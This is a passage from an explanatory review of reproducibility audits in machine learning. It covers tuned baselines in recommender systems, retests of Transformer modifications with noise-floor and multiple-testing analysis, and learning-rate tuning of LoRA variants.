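where b is the overall average, b_u and b_i correct for generous users and popular items, and the dot product p_u · q_i multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the average is 3.5 stars, the user's correction is +0.2 and the film's is −0.1. If p_u = (1.0, −0.5) and q_i = (0.6, 0.4), the dot product is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the predicted rating is 4.0. Training looks for the numbers that give the smallest squared error on the known ratings, with a penalty on large values, called L2 regularization, to prevent overfitting.

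MovieLens 10M is a collection of ten million film ratings. Researchers hide a random tenth of the ratings, predict them, and measure the root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better. New methods lowered the best published error from 0.7815 in 2013 to 0.7634 in 2017, while the matrix factorization baselines in the same papers mostly had errors between 0.80 and 0.83. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) noticed that two of those baselines, listed under different names, were essentially the same method. The errors reported for these two, 0.8256 and 0.803, differed by more than the best published error fell between 2013 and 2017.

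They ran matrix factorization again. When it was fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's numbers a little after each rating, its error was 0.7720. A Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible sets of numbers, had an error of 0.7633. The earlier papers had reported 0.8197 for that version, which placed it among the worst methods. The new result tied with the best published on the benchmark. Adding the date of each rating, a technique from 2009, lowered the error to 0.7587. Further additions of similar age lowered it to 0.7485, but they also used information about which films each user had rated in the hidden tenth of the data, though not the ratings themselves.

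The search behind the 0.7720 covered only eight combinations of learning rate and regularization. Rendle and colleagues chose the range from values that had worked in the Netflix Prize, a film-rating competition that ended in 2009. They suspect that a hyperparameter search is no substitute for experience with a method, because a newcomer may search the wrong range or overlook a step that an expert takes for granted, such as shuffling the data. Significance tests don't reveal a poorly set up baseline either. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, but setting it up properly improved its result by 0.056.

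The Netflix Prize showed how long it takes to get a simple method right. Published errors for plain matrix factorization on the competition's data fell from 0.9094 in 2007 to 0.8985 in 2008. The competition's best entry, which combined many models, improved by about the same amount between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Any reduction in error helped contestants, even if it came from an old method, whereas researchers can rarely publish a better score for someone else's baseline.

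Rendle and colleagues did not retune the newer methods, which they say might also improve with tuning. Their results remove the evidence for a gain on MovieLens 10M, but do not show how the methods would rank if experts tuned all of them.

### Neural recommenders against simple methods

Most recommender research had by then moved from predicting ratings to top-n recommendation, or choosing a short list of items for each user. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers that proposed neural methods for this task at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They asked for missing code and data, waited 30 days for an answer, and could reproduce seven of the 18.

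They then compared these seven with much simpler methods. One recommends the most popular items to everybody. ItemKNN recommends items that share past users with the items a person already chose. RP3β takes a three-step random walk from the user to one of their items, to another user of that item, and then to one of that user's items. It also lowers the scores of popular items. They tried 35 settings of each tunable method on each dataset.

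| Neural method | Year | Result against tuned simple methods |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | 2015 | Lost on short lists, won on some long ones |
| NCF | 2017 | Lost on Pinterest; on MovieLens 1M beat the simplest methods but lost to a linear model |
| CVAE | 2017 | Lost on short lists, won on some long ones |
| CMN | 2018 | Lost on all three datasets, on one of them to the popularity list |
| MCRec | 2018 | Lost to ItemKNN on every measure |
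| SpectralCF | 2018 | Lost even to the popularity list on nearly every measure |
| Mult-VAE | 2018 | Beat the simplest methods by 10 to 20%; partly tied with the linear model |

The linear model is SLIM, from 2011, which predicts a user's interest in an item as a weighted sum of that user's other choices. Mult-VAE beat it by as much as 5% on some measures, so part of the reported gain survived. CVAE also beat the older CDL in every configuration, as originally reported. But CDL was a weak baseline, and on lists of 50 items both methods recalled less than half as many relevant articles as a nearest-neighbor method that used the same article texts.

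Some failures had causes other than tuning. The published code for NCF and MCRec used the test set to decide when to stop training. SpectralCF beat all the simple methods by a wide margin on the MovieLens test data that its inventors supplied, but these data contained far more ratings of popular films than a random split would. The advantage vanished on new random splits. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked the inventors about the discrepancy and received no explanation.

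In a longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. Neither figure covers the papers whose code did not run. The first study also did not retune the neural methods, except for SpectralCF. It used the settings originally reported for each dataset, on the grounds that the data and code were the same. This is reasonable for checking a published claim, but it does not establish the best score each neural method could reach.

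### The dot product against a learned similarity

Many later papers used neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which He and colleagues proposed in 2017, as their baseline. NCF keeps the user list p and the item list q of matrix factorization, but instead of taking their dot product, it joins them into one list and feeds that to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers that compute weighted sums and set negative results to zero. A large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product, so a learned similarity seemed unlikely to do worse.

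The difficulty is that an MLP adds its inputs and does not multiply them. It can approximate a product through the identity

pq = [(p + q)² − (p − q)²] / 4

The product pq equals ((p + q)² − (p − q)²)/4, so p = 3 and q = 2 give (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A layer of the network can compute p + q and p − q exactly, but later layers have to approximate each square with straight-line segments. For lists of 128 numbers, the network needs 128 such products and must also learn from the data which number in one list goes with which number in the other, whereas the dot product has both the multiplication and the pairing built in.

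In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) repeated the neural collaborative filtering (NCF) experiments with a tuned dot product. They kept the original data splits, loss and method of sampling items a user had not chosen. For each user, the system ranks one held-out item among 100 random ones, and the hit rate is the percentage of users whose held-out item ranks in the top ten. NeuMF is the NCF variant that combines an MLP with a weighted dot product.

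| Method | MovieLens 1M | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| NeuMF | 70.93 | 87.77 |
| iALS, an older matrix factorization | 71.11 | 87.62 |
| SLIM | 71.62 | 86.79 |
| Matrix factorization, tuned in 2020 | 72.94 | 88.95 |

In the first three rows, which come from Ferrari Dacrema's follow-up study, NeuMF and matrix factorization are about equal. The 2020 version of matrix factorization leads NeuMF by 2.0 and 1.2 points, so a better baseline changed the conclusion even after one careful retest. Its dot product also beat the higher scores in the original NCF paper at every list length, except for one hit rate on MovieLens.

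Rendle and colleagues also corrected how the NCF paper matched model sizes. The NCF paper measured size by the width of the last hidden layer, but a NeuMF model of size 64 by that measure represents each user and item with 192 numbers. Rendle and colleagues instead compared methods that used the same number of values per user and item.

The NCF paper had included a form of matrix factorization, called GMF, which scored much worse. GMF multiplies each term of the dot product by a learned weight w, and Rendle and colleagues show how this can disable L2 regularization. Dividing every number in p and q by 10 and multiplying w by 100 leaves each term w·p·q, and therefore the predictions, unchanged, but cuts the penalty on p and q to a hundredth. Unless the penalty also covers w, training can reduce it this way without constraining the model. The weights don't let the model represent anything new,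 since p or q could absorb them. Rendle and colleagues consider this one probable reason for GMF's low scores, along with poor tuning.

In a second experiment, Rendle and colleagues trained MLPs to predict the dot product of random lists of numbers, with some noise added. More data and wider layers helped, but with lists of 128 numbers and 128,000 simulated users, the MLP's RMSE was still more than 0.02 above that of a true dot product. They had scaled the task to resemble the Netflix data, where a difference of 0.01 is large. An MLP is also slower to use, because fast search algorithms can find the items with the highest dot products among millions, and the researchers knew of no equivalent for MLPs.

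Rendle and colleagues did not run or retune the neural models. They quoted the scores reported by NCF's inventors, and argue that this favors NCF because those scores came from the best stopping point on the test set. Quoting them avoids the suspicion of a botched re-implementation, but a better-tuned MLP might still narrow the gap. Both datasets are also fairly small, and Rendle and colleagues accept that an MLP may do better with much more data. Their result is not an argument against neural networks in general, since many of them end in a dot product.

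### Recommender research in 2025 and 2026

RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, opened a reproducibility track for this kind of checking in 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026) surveyed the track in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* and found that it grew from two papers in its first year to 22 in 2025. Much of that growth came from papers on new datasets and tools, while the number of reproductions stayed fairly stable. One 2021 paper revisited the dot-product comparison, adding three algorithms and 15 metrics. In 2023, Balázs Hidasi co-wrote a study in the track on how other people's implementations affect reproducibility. It was something close to a reply to criticism, since he was lead author of a 2016 paper on a recurrent recommender that simple methods had often beaten in retests.

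Recent audits still find the old problems. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined methods that try to infer a user's purpose, such as buying a gift. They could run the code for five of 13 papers (38%), almost the same share as in 2019. Each of the five methods was less accurate than at least one tuned older method. Training KGIN, one of the five, on its largest dataset took about 33 hours, while the older ItemKNN took under three minutes and was more accurate.

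All five papers restricted the embedding size (the length of the lists p and q) for most or all of their baselines, often to 32 or 64 numbers. One paper's stated reason was "for a fair comparison". But embedding size is a hyperparameter, and matrix factorization tends to improve with longer lists; the best plain version on MovieLens 10M used 512 numbers. Fixing the same small size for every method therefore holds some of them back.

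The same audit shows the risk of leaving a new method at its published settings. DGCF, a graph-based method, recalled 13.3% of the relevant items on one dataset with its inventors' settings. Other researchers' settings raised this to 17.3%, close to the published 17.9%. RP3β still did better, at 18.3%, but most of its apparent lead had come from DGCF's poor settings. Shehzad and colleagues also point to a study of graph-based recommenders in which some complex models beat extensively tuned traditional ones.

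Studies of recommender systems have found similar results. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) could not confirm most of the claims it checked in papers on graph-based methods. Some of those papers had used recent baselines that were weaker than simpler, older ones, and on the Amazon-Book dataset the supposed state of the art had become significantly worse. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (2025), Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach examined four recommenders from 2023 and 2024 based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. They found that well-tuned simpler methods consistently exceeded even the results reported in the models' original papers.

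More researchers now publish their code, but usually only for the new model. As Shehzad, Breuer and colleagues (2025) argue in *We share our code online*, this is not enough when the main claim is that the model beats others, because nobody can check how the others were run. None of the five papers on intent-aware methods shared code for its baselines or tuning. In April 2026, ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems announced a new policy on offline studies, and *ACM TORS Raises the Bar* (2026) lists weak baselines and insufficient tuning among the reasons for it. The audits cover papers published before the policy, so they can't show whether it works.

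Meanwhile, the field has moved on to generative recommendation, in which a language model produces the next item's code piece by piece. These codes, called semantic IDs, reflect what an item is like, and researchers have proposed many ways to construct them. According to *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (September 2026), nobody had yet compared these designs systematically in a common framework.

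## Transformer modifications in one codebase

After 2017 the Transformer gradually replaced recurrent networks in language modelling, and researchers published modified versions of it. Two studies, from 2021 and 2026, each re-implemented many of these modifications in a single codebase and trained them with one recipe. Both concluded that most of the modifications do not help. The 2026 study also measured how much scores vary by chance, which allows a closer check of that conclusion.

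### The parts of a Transformer block

A Transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, and each block has two sublayers. In the attention sublayer, a token collects information from other tokens. The model computes a query for the token and a key and a value for every token it may look at, and the dot product of query and key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores s_1 to s_n into positive weights that add up to 1:

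w_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The feed-forward sublayer then processes each token's vector separately. It widens the vector, applies a simple function called an activation to each number, and narrows the vector again.

The residual path adds each sublayer's input to its output, so information can travel through the stack unchanged. Normalization rescales vectors to a standard size. The original Transformer normalized after the addition (post-norm), while most later models normalize the input of each sublayer (pre-norm), which makes training more stable. Researchers have proposed changes to attention, the feed-forward layer, normalization and the residual path.

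### The T5 study of 2021

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, re-implemented more than 40 modifications in the codebase of T5, a Google language model. Their baseline had 223 million weights. They trained each variant on web text, then fine-tuned it for language understanding, summarization and question answering. They separately trained each variant to translate from English to German. Nearly all variants used the same hyperparameters, and where possible each matched the baseline in either number of weights or amount of computation.

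Of the 51 variants in the results table, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss (log perplexity) than the baseline's 1.838, five of them by about 0.01 or less. Most of the useful changes were small, needed more weights or time, or came from the same codebase. SwiGLU, an activation that multiplies the outputs of two parallel layers, lowered the loss to 1.789. RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, lowered it to 1.821 and ran faster. The success of methods from the same codebase suggests that a gain can depend on implementation details. To check for bugs, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to review the code. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

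They also tested whether tuning could improve a method that had performed poorly. The Universal Transformer applies one block repeatedly instead of stacking different blocks. With the standard settings, its loss was 2.40 after an eighth of the training, against 2.182 for the baseline. Of 25 further configurations, 23 did no better than this first attempt, and the best reached 2.265, still worse than the baseline. The two that did better cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removed most of the repetition that distinguishes the method.

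SwiGLU and RMSNorm have since become standard. Both are part of the baseline in the 2026 study, so the newer modifications were compared with a network that already included some of the successful ones from 2021.

### The Tencent retest of 2026

In May 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with methods published since 2020. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* counts 20 modifications, but one of the 20 configurations is the unmodified baseline, which leaves 19. Ten of them change attention, three the feed-forward layer, two the normalization and four the residual path, with each combination counted once.

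The baseline resembles Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and has 1.2 billion weights in 24 blocks. Zhao and colleagues trained every configuration on 23 billion tokens of the same English text, with the same optimizer, learning rate and schedule, and did not tune any method separately. One run took about 16 hours on eight accelerators. They tested each model on 12 benchmarks covering everyday reasoning, school science, reading comprehension and predicting the last word of a passage.

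Their main measure is average accuracy over the 12 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline averaged 0.4829. Some tasks are not very informative at this size. For example, the baseline answered 27% of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%.

### Measuring the noise floor

To find out how much the average varies by chance, Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline with three seeds. The scores were 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, with a standard deviation of 0.00208, or about 0.2 percentage points. This is the noise floor. They then expressed each method's lead over the baseline as a z-score, the number of standard deviations it amounts to. For Softpick, the best method, the calculation is

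z = (0.4922 − 0.4829) / 0.00208 = 4.47

If Softpick made no difference and scores followed a bell curve with this standard deviation, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about eight times in a million. This probability is the p-value. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-score of about 2.

Among many methods, some can pass by luck. If 19 methods have no effect and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests. Softpick's p-value rises to 0.00015 and stays significant. QK-Norm's p-value (z-score 2.51) rises from 0.012 to 0.23 and is no longer significant. After the correction, a method needs a z-score of about 3.0, or a lead of 0.6 percentage points.

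| Method | What it changes | Accuracy, 1.2B weights | z | Lead over baseline, 3B weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Attention: removes weights below the average | 0.4922 | +4.47 | +0.0095 |
| HybridNorm | Pre-norm for attention, post-norm for feed-forward | 0.4896 | +3.19 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | Attention: normalizes queries and keys | 0.4882 | +2.51 | +0.0139 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each sublayer | 0.4880 | +2.45 | +0.0099 |
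| ReLU² | Feed-forward: squared activation | 0.4878 | +2.36 | +0.0093 |
| Selective Attention | Attention: plays down distracting tokens | 0.4874 | +2.15 | +0.0107 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combination | 0.4863 | +1.60 | +0.0169 |
| Gated + QK-Norm | Attention: adds a gate to the output | 0.4855 | +1.23 | not run |
| Softmax-Cap | Attention: limits scores to ±50 | 0.4854 | +1.18 | not run |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combination | 0.4852 | +1.11 | +0.0118 |
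| Value-Residual | Attention: reuses values from the first block | 0.4846 | +0.81 | not run |
| GeGLU | Feed-forward: close relative of SwiGLU | 0.4834 | +0.20 | not run |
| Baseline | | 0.4829 | 0 | 0 |
| DenseFormer | Residual: weighted average of earlier blocks | 0.4809 | −0.97 | not run |
| Diff-Attn | Attention: subtracts one set of weights from another | 0.4779 | −2.45 | not run |
| LayerScale | Residual: scales each sublayer's output | 0.4738 | −4.42 | not run |
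| Hyper-Connections | Residual: several parallel paths | 0.4626 | −9.79 | diverged |
| AttnRes | Residual: attention over earlier blocks | 0.4218 | −29.47 | −0.0667 |
| SSMax | Attention: scales scores with text length | 0.4208 | −29.94 | diverged |
| Sigmoid Attention | Attention: replaces softmax with a sigmoid | 0.3217 | −77.68 | −0.1803 |

Six methods have a z-score above 2, six have one below −2, and seven fall in between. After a Bonferroni correction, two of the six improvements (Softpick and HybridNorm) and five of the six declines remain significant.

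Ordinary softmax never removes a token completely, because its weights are always positive. The retest uses a simpler formula for Softpick than the published one. It subtracts 1/n from each attention weight, where n is the number of tokens, and sets negative results to zero. With four tokens and weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, only the first stays above zero, at 0.45.

### Failures that the loss understates

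Pretraining loss takes less work to measure than accuracy on 12 benchmarks, and many architecture studies rely on it. Narang and colleagues found that it predicted task performance fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.87 for their three fine-tuning tasks. One exception was transparent attention, which finished with a loss only 2% above the baseline's but scored 54.3 on language understanding, compared with the baseline's 71.7.

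The retest found the same problem in newer methods:

| Method | Validation loss | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.489 | |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | −16.1 |
| SSMax | 2.563 | −6.2 |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | −6.1 |

SSMax and AttnRes lost almost the same amount of accuracy, although the loss rose by 3% for one and 13% for the other. Sigmoid Attention had the lowest loss of the three but by far the lowest accuracy.

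The reason is probably that the loss averages over every token in ordinary text, and a model can predict many of them from the few words before them. LAMBADA, one of the 12 benchmarks, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which often depends on one particular word much earlier. Softmax can put nearly all its weight on that word. In the retest's version of Sigmoid Attention, each weight is a number between 0 and 1 divided by the number of tokens, so in a text of 1,024 tokens no single token can contribute more than 1/1,024 of its value. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 42% to almost zero.

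This doesn't fully explain the 16-point drop in the average. Losing all 42 points on one of 12 tasks lowers the average by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues report a drop of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tasks, which lowers the average by at most another 7.3. The total is under 11 points, so some of the figures for individual tasks must be wrong.

Anyone comparing losses would still have ranked Sigmoid Attention and SSMax below the baseline, but could not have predicted how badly they would do on the benchmarks. Sigmoid Attention's loss was 0.058 above the baseline's, about four times the 0.015 change in loss when Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different hardware. That retraining changed the baseline's average accuracy by only 0.0001.

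### From 1.2 to 3 billion weights

Zhao and colleagues next scaled 13 of the configurations up to 3 billion weights and 28 blocks, using the same recipe and again 23 billion tokens. Ten finished training, but HybridNorm, SSMax and Hyper-Connections diverged, meaning that their training became unstable. HybridNorm's failure is important because it had passed the strict test at 1.2 billion weights. It diverged with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500, so chance is an unlikely cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to its post-norm component, because post-norm is known to become unstable in deep networks, but they accept that a different recipe might have stabilized it.

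All seven of the promising methods that finished beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their average lead grew from 0.5 points at the smaller size to 1.2 points. The ranking changed considerably. Softpick fell from first to sixth of the seven, and the combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU, whose lead had been within the noise at 1.2 billion weights, came first. The top three configurations all include QK-Norm, which had failed the Bonferroni test.

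The seven results are not independent, because each compares one run of a method with the same single baseline run. If that baseline run was unlucky, all seven leads are inflated by the same amount. It would have to be very unlucky to account for even the smallest lead, which is 4.5 times the noise floor from the smaller models, but nobody measured the noise at 3 billion weights. The ranking is much less certain. The methods in fourth to seventh place are within 0.0014 of one another, so another seed could easily reorder them.

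### How far the evidence supports the headline

The results fit the literal claim that "most do not transfer." Six of the 19 modifications had a z-score above 2. Two combinations had smaller leads, within the noise, that grew to more than a point with 3 billion weights. Counting them brings the total to eight, still fewer than half. But a method that fails a strict test may still help. Suppose a method truly adds half a percentage point, the average lead of the seven candidates at 1.2 billion weights. That is 2.4 standard deviations, below the Bonferroni threshold of 3.0, so a single run would clear the threshold only about 27% of the time.

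The Bonferroni correction is strict because it is designed to avoid even one false alarm. Zhao and colleagues also tried the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the accepted results. Under this procedure, five methods count as improvements instead of two, with QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm and ReLU² added. The raw count also suggests that several of the small gains are real. If none of the 19 methods had an effect, we would expect fewer than one on average to fall beyond ±2, but six were above +2.

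However, all these z-scores treat the noise floor as known exactly, but it comes from only three runs. Wightman and colleagues used 100 to measure the spread for ResNet-50. With three, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from half to six times the measured one. A t-test accounts for this uncertainty. To compare one run with three, it divides the z-score by √(1 + 1/3), which reduces Softpick's from 4.47 to 3.87. With so few runs, 3.87 corresponds to a p-value of 0.06, even before correcting for the number of methods.

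Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick with three seeds. Comparing three runs with three gives a p-value of 0.0053, which the Bonferroni correction (multiplying by 19) raises to 0.10. HybridNorm had only one run at this size. So neither of the two methods that passed the Bonferroni test would pass it with a t-test. The true noise is probably not much larger than measured, since QK-Norm and Softpick varied even less across their three seeds (0.0015 and 0.0013). The retest is convincing evidence of the large failures, but it can't establish how many of the other methods bring a small gain.

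A few of the null results were also predictable. Softmax-Cap limits attention scores to ±50, and Zhao and colleagues note that scores almost never reach that limit with texts of 1,024 tokens. GeGLU differs from the baseline's SwiGLU only in its activation function. In the 2021 study the two had almost the same loss, 1.792 and 1.789, and both clearly beat the older design. GeGLU's advantage over that design had therefore transferred, but a comparison with SwiGLU could not show it. Zhao and colleagues do not present their list as a random sample of published methods, and they limit their headline claim to the methods they chose.

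### The inventors' own results

The researchers who proposed the tested methods do not seem to have replied publicly to the retest, but some of their original papers bear on it. The most surprising comparison is for Softpick, which did best in the retest. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) reported that the method matched softmax at 340 million weights. At 1.8 billion, a size similar to the retest's, it was worse on every benchmark, by almost 6 points on LAMBADA. The paper used a different formula from the retest and reused the softmax model's hyperparameters. Its main aim was to stop attention from piling up on the first token and to avoid the extreme internal values that come with it, which make a model hard to compress.

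The retest roughly agrees with the original results for HybridNorm at the size both tested. In *HybridNorm*, Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.2 billion weights on a trillion tokens, over 40 times as many tokens as in the retest. The average over eight tasks rose by 0.26 points, or by 1.16 points in a variant that treats the first block differently. In the retest, the method gained 0.67 points. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a 29-block model without trouble, one block more than in the run that diverged, but their model had only 543 million weights and an additional normalization step that the retest's version lacked.

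Hyper-Connections replaces the single residual path with several parallel ones and learns how each sublayer reads from and writes to them. In the retest, it ended 2 points below the baseline. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit may appear only in much larger models, and describe the original gains as coming from a model with 671 billion weights. But Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, tested models with 1 and 7 billion weights. At 1 billion, four paths raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.8%, so model size can't explain the failure at 1.2 billion. Training length might explain it, since Zhu and colleagues used 500 billion tokens. The re-implementation might also explain it, because it left out the mixing between paths.

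Tencent has since adopted methods related to two that did not beat the baseline in its own retest. According to its model card, the 770-billion-weight *Hy4 Preview* uses a gated form of attention and identity Hyper-Connections, a version of Hyper-Connections whose parallel paths do not mix. Tencent released the model on August 28, three months after the retest (Channel Insider, *Tencent Hy4 Challenges Chinese AI Rivals With 770B Parameters*, 2026).

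A company's decision to use a method doesn't show how much the method contributes. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, measured this in a shared-backbone comparison in November. They used mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a small part of their weights for each token. In a model with 30 billion weights, identity Hyper-Connections raised the average score over 14 benchmarks from 59.3 to 62.8. The original form of the method had brought a similar gain in a model half that size. Zhang and colleagues were proposing a further variant of their own, so they had little reason to overstate the identity version's gain. The identity version lowered the loss only from 1.579 to 1.561, about 1%, so this gain would also have looked small if they had compared only losses.

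## Low-rank fine-tuning: LoRA variants at their own best learning rates

The Transformer retests trained nearly every method with the same settings, so some methods may have failed only because the settings did not suit them. Researchers who compare fine-tuning methods can more easily tune each one separately, since fine-tuning takes far less computation than training a model from scratch. In early 2026, two groups retested variants of LoRA, the standard adapter method for large language models, and searched for the best learning rate for each one. Both found that plain LoRA, once tuned, matches most of the methods meant to replace it.

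### What LoRA trains and what the variants change

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the optimizer has to store extra numbers for each weight it changes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead trains a small addition to the frozen weights. Where a layer would multiply its input x by a matrix of weights W, LoRA computes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W is an m × n matrix, A is r × n and B is m × r. The rank r is a small number such as 8, and α scales the update added to W. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million weights, but A and B at rank 8 contain only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, engineers can add (α/r)BA to W so that the finished model runs as fast as the original.

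PiSSA and MiLoRA change the starting values of A and B. Both use the singular value decomposition, which splits W into a sum of simple matrices ordered from strongest to weakest. PiSSA starts BA as the sum of the r strongest, so training updates the most important part of W from the first step. MiLoRA uses the r weakest, to preserve the model's pretrained knowledge. Both subtract the starting BA from the frozen matrix, which leaves the model's initial output unchanged.

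LoRA-GA uses a sample of the task's data to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which full fine-tuning would first move W. It applies the same decomposition to the gradient and chooses A and B so that LoRA's first step resembles that of full fine-tuning.

DoRA keeps LoRA's starting values but trains the length and the direction of each column of the weight matrix separately. It replaces W with

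s(W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

where ‖W + BA‖ is the length of each column and s is a new length for that column, which the model learns.

The papers that introduced these methods reported large gains. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko et al., 2026) cites improvements over LoRA of about 10% for PiSSA on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 37.2% for DoRA on commonsense questions. The paper introducing LoFT, a later method that adjusts the optimizer, reported a further 40.0% over DoRA in the same setting.

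### The audit of 64 papers

Lee and colleagues suspected that such gains came from poorly tuned baselines. They checked 64 papers (54 from conferences and journals, 10 preprints) that proposed a LoRA variant and compared it with plain LoRA. A paper counted as having tuned the learning rate only if it tried at least three values for plain LoRA, not just for the new method.

By this standard, 46 of the 64 papers used a fixed learning rate, including those on PiSSA, MiLoRA, DoRA and LoRA-GA. Only one of the 64 tuned all three key hyperparameters (learning rate, batch size and rank) for the baseline. The standard is strict, since LoRA-GA is among the 46 even though its inventors tried two learning rates, and Lee and colleagues ignored any tuning on older, smaller types of language model. But many of the papers that did tune gave only the final best score, so readers can't tell whether the search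 covered each method's best learning rate.

### Ten methods, each with its own learning rate

Lee and colleagues retested plain LoRA and nine variants in one codebase. They fine-tuned four language models, with 0.6, 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, on mathematics, programming, commonsense questions or general instructions. They tried learning rates across about three orders of magnitude, each roughly 1.8 times the previous one. For some combinations of model and task, they also varied the batch size and the rank.

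A search like this takes a lot of compute. One results table for the 1-billion-weight model required 540 training runs, because it covers five methods, three batch sizes and 12 learning rates, with three seeds each. Lee and colleagues therefore ran all ten methods only on the two smallest models, with one task each, and at most five methods in the other experiments. The table below gives the gap between the best and worst methods at rank 128, after tuning.

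| Model | Task | Methods | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mathematics | 10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Mathematics | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | Programming | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | Mathematics | 5 | 1.81 |

The two largest gaps give little support to the variants. On the 13-billion-weight model, the best variant beat plain LoRA by only 0.53 points, so most of the gap comes from variants that did worse than LoRA. In the programming test, which used a batch size of 128, LoRA came last, 1.75 points behind Init[AB], a variant that gives both A and B random starting values. LoRA did better with a batch size of 16, and its deficit shrinks to 0.88 points if each method uses the better of the two sizes. The Llama results also come from single runs, so it is unclear how much of these gaps is due to chance.

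### One pair of methods, three conclusions

The results for Gemma-3-1B show how a fixed learning rate can determine the outcome of a comparison. The scores are average accuracy in percent on two sets of math problems, with a batch size of 64 and a rank of 128.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 0.00011 | 15.65 | 19.52 | +3.87 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | **20.68** | +3.14 |
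| 0.00036 | 19.73 | 20.59 | +0.86 |
| 0.00063 | **20.46** | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| 0.002 | 13.33 | 9.57 | −3.76 |

When both methods are trained with the same recipe at a learning rate of 0.0002, PiSSA beats LoRA by 3.14 points, a relative improvement of 18%. When the shared learning rate is 0.00063, LoRA wins by 1.35 points. A paper could report either result, depending on which rate it used. With each method at its own best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.22 points, but the standard deviation across seeds is almost 0.8 for both, so the methods are tied. All three comparisons use the same backbone, data and code.

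Each method's best score is the highest of 12 test scores, which inflates it slightly. Both methods had the same 12 learning rates, so this should not favor either much.

The batch size can also reverse the result. At a learning rate of 0.0002, PiSSA leads by 3.14 points with batches of 64 and by 3.69 with batches of 128, but LoRA leads by 0.91 with batches of 16. This happens because the best learning rate rises with the batch size. For LoRA, it was 0.0002 with batches of 16, 0.00063 with 64 and 0.0011 with 128. According to Lee and colleagues, *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) shows that the choice of batch size could account for the advantages reported for PiSSA and MiLoRA.

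Tuning the batch size cannot replace tuning the learning rate. With the learning rate fixed at 0.00002, PiSSA scored at most 16.1% at any of the three batch sizes. Tuning the learning rate raised its score to about 20.6% at each batch size.

The best learning rate also depends on the rank. For plain LoRA on the same model, it was 5.6 times as high at rank 4 as at rank 256. If researchers use one learning rate for all ranks, a higher rank may seem not to help. Lee and colleagues think this partly explains why several papers, including DoRA's, found no steady improvement from raising the rank.

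### Why PiSSA needs a lower learning rate

Lee and colleagues trace the different learning rates to the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the weights change. Suppose that the loss along one direction is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

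If λ is 4, a learning rate of 0.25 reaches the minimum in one step, and any rate above 0.5 overshoots so far that x grows. If λ is 40, the curvature is ten times as large, so these rates fall to a tenth of their values, 0.025 and 0.05.

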